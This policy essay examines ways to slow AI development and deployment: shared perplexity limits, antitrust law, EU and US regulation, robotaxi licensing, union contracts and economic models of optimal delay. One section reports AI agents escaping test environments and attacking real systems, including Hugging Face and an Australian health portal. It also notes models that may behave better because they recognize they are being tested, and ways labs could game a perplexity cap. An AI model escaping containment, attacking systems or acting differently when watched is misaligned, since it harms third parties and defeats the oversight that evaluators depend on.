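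### A limit that laboratories would share

Laboratories could wait longer if their rivals waited too. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) describes the limits as a way to keep people in control of their future. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that didn't comply.

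OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. If the model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/128, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid training a model whose perplexity fell below an agreed number.

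Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the score has remained useful while many tests of AI have become too easy. It also gives early warning. OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the independent evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of those scores. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

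Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. In an example Lorica takes from OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Under a limit on perplexity, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

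The size of this loophole is uncertain. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 analysis by Ivanov, compared models with published weights and found that those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading laboratories, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, or between 16 and 34 months at the ends of the interval. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, since a laboratory under a limit would work harder on everything the limit did not cover.

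A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives that letter zero probability, and yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might not be able to tell cheating from honest changes in how a company divides text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict. Also, if researchers kept finding better methods while the limit lasted, a laboratory could use them all at once when the limit was relaxed and return close to its old path.

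Larsen and colleagues would still accept the limit if a competent outsider enforced it. A delay followed by a jump does harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Once laboratories had a working standard, they could also extend it to other kinds of progress. I put more weight than they do on the lack of an enforcer, because companies cannot settle a dispute using a number that each measures on its own private text.

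### Competition law

Bell could set its pace without an agreement with rivals, but AI laboratories would need one, and the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Industry supporters of a slowdown say they want it for everyone's safety, but courts have been unsympathetic to that kind of reason. When the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

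Regulators have also acted against rivals for agreeing to hold back a technology. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI laboratories say they want to hold back technology that could harm the public, not technology that protects it, but a court would still ask whether they had agreed to sell customers a worse product than competition would have produced.

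Laboratories could avoid an agreement by each setting its own limit. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as a measure that laboratories "could individually use" to slow down. Separate limits are probably safer in law, though a court might still find an agreement if the laboratories negotiated over their limits and then published matching ones. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits.

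An antitrust exemption could weaken competition. In *dario, please!* (2026), on the blog POP RDI; RET;, a critic reads Amodei's September essay as a request for an antitrust waiver and for rules restricting models with downloadable weights. Whatever Amodei intended, letting a few companies agree on how fast to improve their products might also make it easier for them to keep prices up and newcomers out. Congress made a similar trade in 1921, when it let AT&T resume buying its competitors under federal oversight, and AT&T remained dominant for another 60 years.

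### What governments have done

American law does not yet limit the speed of AI development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

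The bill Amodei now proposes would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. No commission had comparable power over Bell's research. Lifland supports the proposal but expects officials to make contested judgments, because nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

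For now the United States relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors will start work a month before they have standards to apply. The accord's deadlines cover paperwork and staffing and don't require any company to postpone a model. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

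The European Union has more power. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of €1.2 billion. Losing access to the market could cost it more, and only that penalty would delay deployment.

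The Commission has not yet tested how far these powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's October report on the Commission's inquiries, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the AI Act can slow the sale of a model in Europe but has much less influence over how a company in California builds one. A company could also offer its newest models everywhere except Europe.

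Chip controls slow only one side. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Since November 19, an American rule has required a license for this when the data center supplies significant computing power to a Chinese company, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Amodei wants Congress to go further and backs three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

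A longer American lead over China would let American laboratories safely wait longer. But nothing obliges them to wait, and a laboratory with a bigger lead over its Chinese competitors could still race its American ones. Export controls also make cooperation harder to negotiate, since China has to discuss restraint with the government that is restricting its access to chips.

The two governments have at least started to talk. In September they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but did not say what they would be.

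### Where AI needs permission to operate

Waymo's driverless taxis are the closest modern parallel to Bell's conversions. The company opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. In a new city it typically maps the streets, drives with a trained employee at the wheel, and then removes the employee, often carrying its own staff before the public. As Bell did with the dial, Waymo prepares city by city, and if the preparation goes badly in one, people elsewhere are unaffected.

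California requires companies to get permission from its motor vehicle department to run cars without drivers and separate permission from its utilities commission to carry paying passengers, so the state can withdraw permission in stages. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's November report on the company. The report says the cars were still running a week later on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

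Bell could not have retreated like this, because it put the old switchboard out of use on the night of the cutover. A city that loses its robotaxis for a month still has buses, taxis and people who can drive. Regulators have less freedom to be strict as the older service disappears.

Waymo's conversions are also less independent than Bell's because its cars in different cities share much of their software. A fault that appears in Los Angeles may also exist in Phoenix. After California acted, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops.

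The safety data make it harder to justify holding the cars back. An analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and an average over all its miles does not show how the cars behave in rare situations like a closed freeway. California was able to act on those situations without ruling on the cars in general.

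California's reasons concerned safety. Like the commissions that approved dial exchanges, its regulators decide whether a service is safe and fit for the public, and considering the loss of drivers' jobs is not usually part of their role. A state legislature could make it part of their role, but a regulator that used safety as a pretext for protecting jobs would probably lose in court.

Other regulators can delay AI where it needs a license. The Food and Drug Administration reviews much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease before companies may sell it. Federal aviation rules require at least two pilots on a large airliner, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025 but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

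The Illinois law stops a clinic in Chicago from offering an AI therapist, but the clinic's patients can still describe the same troubles to a general-purpose chatbot at home. Licenses control AI best when the AI is tied to something that is hard to hide or move, such as a car, an aircraft or a hospital's liability for its patients. Regulators have much less control over an insurance company that uses a model to draft letters, because drafting letters has never required a license.

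### Automation clauses in union contracts

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have won limits on automation, which the telephone operators could not do. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation. The contract that its members ratified the following February runs until September 2030. It forbids equipment that works without any human involvement and lets employers introduce partly automated equipment only after the two sides agree on staffing.

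The dockworkers had two advantages. Ships must unload somewhere, and moving a port's traffic takes time and money. The dockworkers also bargained while the ports still depended on them, whereas the telephone operators did not strike over the dial until 1923, when Bell was already installing it.

The clause delays automation only while the union can get it renewed, and only at the ports the contract covers. Shippers can send some cargo through Canada or the West Coast instead. On the West Coast, a different union accepted new machinery in 1960 in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Hollywood's writers took a middle course in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Studios could not require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it with the studio's consent.

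Few office workers could do the same. Unions represent only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States, and the work most exposed to AI, such as customer support and programming, is easy to move to another firm or country. A union of support staff could win notice, retraining or severance. If it tried to ban AI, the employer could give the work to a contractor that used it.

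### How long each delay could last

A single laboratory can create a delay of weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown. A delay of several months would need a law that bound all the American laboratories. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be shorter than their lead over China, so they would still be ahead even if China did not slow down in return. Delays can last for years in licensed services like robotaxis and in a few strongly unionized workplaces, because the machine has to be in a particular place and somebody there can refuse it. I see no comparably strong way to delay AI in ordinary office work, because each employer decides for itself and its competitors may not wait.

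The AI Futures Project objects that most of this effort goes to the wrong place. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so no combination of domestic laws would be enough. He worries about a danger that would appear first inside a laboratory, when AI takes over the research that improves AI, and a freeway ban or a port contract would do nothing to prevent it. He wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

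Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." On feasibility, the comparison with Bell gives Lifland some support. A telephone company could set the pace because few people had to agree. The same is roughly true of frontier development, which depends on perhaps a dozen laboratories, one dominant chip designer and two governments, while the spread of existing models through the economy depends on millions of decisions. An agreement to stop training larger models could therefore be easier to reach and check than an agreement to use today's models slowly.

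It would still require the United States and China to inspect each other's data centers, or to find another way to prove that neither was training AI in secret. They are a long way from that. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that neither government's written statements mentioned this.

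## Whether slower AI deployment would be better

The laboratories, legislators, licensing bodies and unions that could delay AI would still need a good reason to do so. Economists have offered two. Slower change could reduce displaced workers' losses, and it could give people time to discover what the technology does wrong before they depend on it. Both arguments hold only under conditions that some uses of AI don't meet.

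### When displaced workers gain from delay

The cost of changing jobs does not by itself justify a slower change. The economist Michael Mussa made this point about a country removing its tariffs in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization* (1984). He argued that people who face the right prices will already weigh the cost of moving against the gain, so a government that spreads the change over more years just keeps them in the wrong jobs for longer. To justify delay, one has to show a problem other than the cost of changing jobs.

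For Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, the problem is that workers cannot insure themselves against the automation of their occupation. In their economic model, a machine arrives that can do the work of some occupations and gets cheaper every year. Wages in those occupations fall with the cost of the machine. Workers leave for other jobs at a steady rate, and in the long run everyone earns more. Until they get out, though, the remaining workers are poorer than everybody else, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. A temporary tax on the machine keeps their wages up for a while. Leaving out a similar term for all other workers, the best tax rate in a given year is:

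(wages of workers still in the occupation ÷ spending on the machines) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers) × (percentage fall in their wage when machine use rises by 1 percent)

Suppose the remaining workers earn $40 billion, firms spend $60 billion on the machines, a dollar is worth 30 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and 1 percent more machine use lowers their wage by 0.4 percent. The tax is then (40/60) × 0.3 × 0.4, or 8 percent. Ten years later, if a quarter of the workers have left and spending on machines has doubled, the tax is 3 percent, and it falls to zero once everyone has left.

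The case for slowing automation depends most on how fast workers leave the affected jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Americans in routine jobs moved out at 2.7 percent a year after 1985, a rate at which half of them would take about 26 years to leave. Their income fell by 12 percent by 2000 and recovered only by 2025. A tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 percent over the first decade, falling afterward, would have eliminated their losses. Lehr and Restrepo also find that Colombia's rapid tariff cuts of 1990 would have been the right speed only if about 20 percent of the affected workers had moved each year, but only about 3 percent did. Telephone operators left much faster than either group, with turnover of up to 40 percent a year, so a tax on dial equipment would soon have protected few people except career operators.

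Lehr and Restrepo do not recommend slowing the technology, and they find no gain from slower progress in the two cases they test, routine jobs and Chinese imports. A small tax stops only barely profitable uses and raises revenue the government can hand out, while slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises none. Their result therefore supports taxing some deployment but not slowing development. They also leave out learning by doing, the improvement that comes from using a technology. If later users learn from earlier ones, as Bell learned from its early dial exchanges, firms may already be adopting too slowly.

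Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar policy without assuming that the government wants to help poorer workers. Their argument starts with the fact that many displaced workers cannot borrow. Suppose automation costs a worker $100 now and brings the same worker $140 in five years. An investor who can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere would accept this trade, because $100 would grow to only $122. But consider a worker who expects to spend $30,000 this year and $40,000 a year by then, and who cannot borrow against the higher income. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, this worker would want about $162 in five years to make up for losing $100 now. Firms use the investor's calculation, so they automate too early.

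This argument requires both that workers take a long time to find new jobs and that they run into a limit on borrowing. If they could move at once, their income would not dip and then recover, so they would have no reason to borrow. Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy since 1980 and compared the market's speed with the best one:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for automation to get halfway, without a tax | 16 years |
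| Time for automation to get halfway, with the best tax | 22 years |
| The tax | About 5% at first, 7% after a decade, near zero by year 25 |
| Welfare of workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Welfare of other workers | −0.19% |
| Welfare of later generations | −0.08% |
| Overall welfare | +0.20% |

In the working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the overall gain at 4 percent, 20 times the later figure. The smaller gain could disappear if the cost of delay were even slightly underestimated. They also note that AI that handles language tends to affect skilled workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or drivers, which weakens the case for slowing it.

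*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) adds a limit on how many people an economy can retrain. In its model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If AI eventually takes over a share *i* of jobs and κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption, the number of newly displaced workers peaks at *i*κ/4 of the workforce per year. With *i* at 20 percent and κ at 0.4, most of the change takes about 11 years, and AI displaces 2 percent of the workforce in the worst year. Doubling κ halves the time and raises the peak to 4 percent, but the total number of displaced workers stays the same.

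In this model, a worker who sees long queues for retraining and falling wages may permanently stop looking for a job. Levy Yeyati concludes that the best pace of deployment is slower than the one the market produces, because no firm takes into account the crowding it causes. This conclusion depends on the assumption that workers give up permanently. If they come back when jobs improve, much of the harm from faster deployment disappears. The assumption fits some telephone operators over 25, who were out of work in the census up to ten years later, better than it fits young people.

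### Whom AI is affecting so far

These three studies suggest that slower deployment would mainly protect people who already work in an occupation being automated. Dial switching hurt operators already on the job, while women who reached working age later found jobs at about the usual rate. The best-known evidence on AI suggests the opposite pattern.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and compares changes in employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment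 of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers did not leave exposed jobs more often than other jobs, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising, especially among older workers, in occupations where people use AI mainly to help them do tasks.

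Something other than AI could explain the pattern, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with allowances for other causes. The table shows how far employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
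| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Work from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The table supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' February paper, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which answered critics who blamed the 2022 rise in interest rates. Education is a harder problem. Allowing for it removes at least half the effect, and with all three allowances neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or education may be part of how AI hurts their job prospects, because language models are best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, allowing for education hides part of the real effect. Evidence from occupations that employ few graduates favors the second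 explanation, since the most exposed of these also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the gain by late 2022. The other 17 came after ChatGPT, when AI should have had its effect, but they continued a decline that had started two years earlier.

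Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and large firms use AI more. The payroll data may therefore be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, or they may only reflect an unusual group of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated what AI caused.

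Studies in Denmark and Norway find little effect on anyone:

- **Denmark.** Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, extends this to early-career jobs.
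- **Norway, all workers.** Hernæs reports that since October 2022 employment has grown by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. For young workers the estimated difference is zero, but imprecise.
- **Norway, by age.** Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, find small losses among the young that could be due to chance. When they pretended that AI had arrived at an earlier date, they got larger effects for most age groups, which suggests that some of the decline was already under way.

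Comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't misses people who were never hired. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces could detect a drop in hiring, so their result is evidence against the American one. But their records end before AI agents became good at long tasks, and Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones. The Norwegian results are harder to dismiss because they cover the whole country and Hernæs updates them every month.

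If the American pattern is real, AI works partly as the dial did, since the telephone companies also cut staff by hiring fewer beginners. The difference is how many other jobs are available. The dial eliminated about 1.5 of every 100 jobs held by young women, and other employers seem to have replaced them. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. By June 2026, for every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, those groups had lost about six jobs and the rest had gained about four. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by 2 percent, while employment in every older group had grown. The four new jobs might have appeared without AI, so they do not prove that young people who missed out on one job found another.

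Experienced workers seem safe so far, and a delay could help these young people by letting those hired during it gain experience before the technology catches up. But AI is improving fast, and experience might not protect them for long. Delay would also encourage students to train for an occupation that is about to shrink. A tax like Beraja and Zorzi's would do little for these young people, because in their model newcomers can choose any occupation and lose from delay.

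### Paying workers and letting the technology go ahead

Lehr and Restrepo, like Beraja and Zorzi, accept that compensation would be better than delay if governments could do it well. If payments reached the right workers in the right amounts, Lehr and Restrepo's best tax would be zero from the start. Employers could use every machine that paid for itself, and the people harmed would share the gains.

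In practice governments have done this badly. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining, longer unemployment benefits and a partial top-up of lower wages for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Officials had to certify that trade had caused each loss, which was slow and partly subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income workers lost to imports, the program paid out less than one extra cent. Since July 2022 the Department of Labor has been unable to certify new groups of workers, so the program serves only those it had already accepted.

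Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 per displaced worker, on average, to help as much as their tax on automation. For a million workers that comes to $20 billion, far more than the government had budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance. They take this as a reason to slow automation, but someone who favors speed could take it as a reason to raise the money, since a one-time payment of $20,000 is small compared with the profit a firm might make from permanently automating a job. Governments could also require firms to pay severance when they automate, which Beraja and Zorzi mention as an alternative to a tax.

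A tax on automation doesn't require anyone to identify the workers who were harmed. It raises wages wherever machines compete with people, so it also helps workers who would never file a claim. The difficulty is deciding which machines to tax. This is fairly easy for a self-service checkout or a driverless truck, but an office may use the same AI subscription to help its lawyers and to avoid hiring assistants, and no tax inspector could separate the two uses.

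Neither remedy suits someone who was not hired. A 23-year-old who is turned down for 40 jobs has no lost wage to replace and cannot show that AI was the reason for any of the rejections. A subsidy for hiring and training beginners would reach her without requiring proof, though it would also pay employers for hiring people they would have hired anyway. Levy Yeyati argues that the better a country is at retraining workers, the faster the automation it can handle, so he would expand retraining and then let adoption accelerate rather than choose between the two.

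### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

The other economic argument for delay concerns harm to the public. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that makes output grow faster but may turn out to be harmful, for example by enabling cyberattacks or flooding a democracy with false information. They call that discovery a disaster. Some of the sectors using the technology will then be unable to give it up. In their model a sector should adopt only when

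αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α (alpha) is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the probability that a disaster is coming (μ, mu), times the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming (λ, lambda), times the chance that the sector could not switch back (η, eta), times the value of everything the sector would lose from then on. That value depends on the damage (δ, delta), the growth rates of the two technologies (gₒ and gₙ) and the rate at which people discount the future (ρ, rho).

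Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and after 20 quiet years it falls to about 8 percent. Their other main assumptions are that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, that half of all sectors could not switch back, and that the discount rate is 4 percent. These figures give the following waiting times:

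| Yearly damage after a disaster, compared with the sector's output | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 years | 9 years |
| Three times | 35 years | 48 years |
| Five times | 43 years | 59 years |

The more dangerous sectors should wait longer for the faster technology than for the slower one, which seems backward. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and that a short delay sacrifices little when the gains will keep growing far into the future. This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4 percent, future damage from a technology that grows at 3.8 percent hardly shrinks in present value. At 5 percent, the sectors with the greatest damage would wait about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the result disappears. These waits of several decades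 illustrate the argument and are not forecasts or advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the technology's danger over time even if nobody uses it. In the table, no sector adopts the technology for at least nine years, yet everyone becomes more confident that it is safe. This assumption may be reasonable for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory. But Bell's engineers learned mostly from converting exchanges, and they would not have found the panel system's faults without using it.

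*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Using a technology more widely reveals its faults, but the company may be unable to undo what it has done. Waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. The regulator in the model does not know what the company has privately learned or how much it stands to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can still get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and moves the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and can go as slowly as it likes.

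A cap works because in this model the company is always at least as eager as society to expand. If it holds back, it must have seen a reason to, so the regulator should let it. A tax on every increase would also discourage useful expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that only a cap remains worth enforcing at every later date, so a company cannot expect the regulator to give in. But they consider a single company. A company with rivals might expand while below the cap just to avoid losing customers, even after learning something worrying.

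The early stages of a gradual deployment have to be large enough to reveal faults. If an AI agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has less than a 10 percent chance of exposing it. A trial of 100,000 uses would almost certainly expose it and would produce about 10 mistakes, whereas going straight to 10 million uses would produce about 1,000. However, no small trial would catch faults that appear only at full scale, when many copies interact.

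### Faults that appeared in testing

Several of the worst AI failures of 2026 happened while companies or institutes were testing the models. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In the same month, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted.

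A slower release to customers would have prevented neither incident, because the harm did not depend on anyone buying the model. A government that monitored only products on the market would have noticed nothing until afterward. This is a serious gap in the argument for pacing deployment. The telephone companies tested machines that could not leave the building, whereas an AI agent with an internet connection can affect strangers on its first day.

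Staging still applies, but inside the laboratory. A company could start a new model with ten agents and add more only after checking what the first ten did. It could also keep the agents off the internet until they had behaved well without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap covers development as well as deployment, and a company or an inspector could count the agents running at once. Internal limits would be less disruptive than a delayed release, because customers would lose nothing if the company planned for two extra weeks of testing.

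Delay after a failure can help too, if developers use the time to correct the model. The UK institute replayed its test and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. A longer pause would not solve that problem unless researchers found better ways to test.

Other people can learn from early, local failures only if they hear about them. Bell owned all its exchanges, so it could apply what it learned at one to the others. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age. For about three months, other agencies with similar systems could not learn from the breach. OpenAI has since become more open, publishing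 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October, according to Fortune. Requiring companies to report such incidents within days would make staged use more informative without delaying deployment.

### What waiting costs

In some uses the benefit of AI is already clear, and each month of delay harms identifiable people. In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read in the usual way by two radiologists or by radiologists using AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method, and raised no more false alarms. That is about 67 more women diagnosed through screening for every 1,000 with cancer. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ecancer.

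The trial does not yet show that the women live longer. Cancers found between screenings, which are often fast-growing, were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Still, a health service that waited another five years for proof of longer lives would miss many early diagnoses.

Supporters of gradual change can reply that the trial is an example of it. Sweden tested the software on a limited number of women, with radiologists still making the decisions, and measured false alarms before relying on it more widely. Further delay isn't needed under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition. A hospital can return to two radiologists if the software fails, so η and the expected loss are small, and even a moderate gain justifies adoption. Under the same condition, waiting is better where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a policy of this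 kind, a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date.

Delaying the whole technology would cost far more than delaying selected uses. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 3.8 percent a year, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's faster case, postponing that change by one year would leave output about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation produced a gain of 0.20 percent. The two figures come from different models and measure different things, but they suggest that the benefit to displaced workers is too small to justify a broad delay without a safety reason.

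Delay can also make the public less safe if it sends customers to a riskier product. Suppose a careful laboratory's model causes one serious failure per million uses and a careless rival's causes three. If people use each model 10 million times, there are 40 failures in total. If the careful laboratory withdraws its model and half of its customers switch to the rival, total use falls by a quarter, but failures rise to 45. In this example the withdrawal helps only if fewer than a third of the customers switch. A rule would remove the problem if it bound both laboratories, but only part of it if it bound only American ones.

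The careful laboratory's third choice is to keep selling the model but withhold the riskiest uses, such as letting agents act without supervision. Customers who only want help with writing would have no reason to leave. Those who want the risky uses would be the most likely to leave, and they might do the most harm with the rival's model.

Finally, limits on speed can protect companies that are already large. If a regulator let every company expand by at most 10 percent a month, a newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's customers could not catch up while the leader also grew at the limit. Large companies can also better afford the lawyers and tests that a permit requires, and they know enough to advise the regulator on what to require, as Bell did about its competitors' devices.

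Regulators could apply the limit only to companies above a certain size, which would let newcomers grow, but they would have to accept more risk from small companies, whose agents can break into a hospital's computers as easily as a large company's can. A tax on use would charge large and small companies in proportion to their sales, but it would not stop a company that was willing to pay. For the most dangerous uses, regulators would probably need independent inspectors and the same firm limit for every company.
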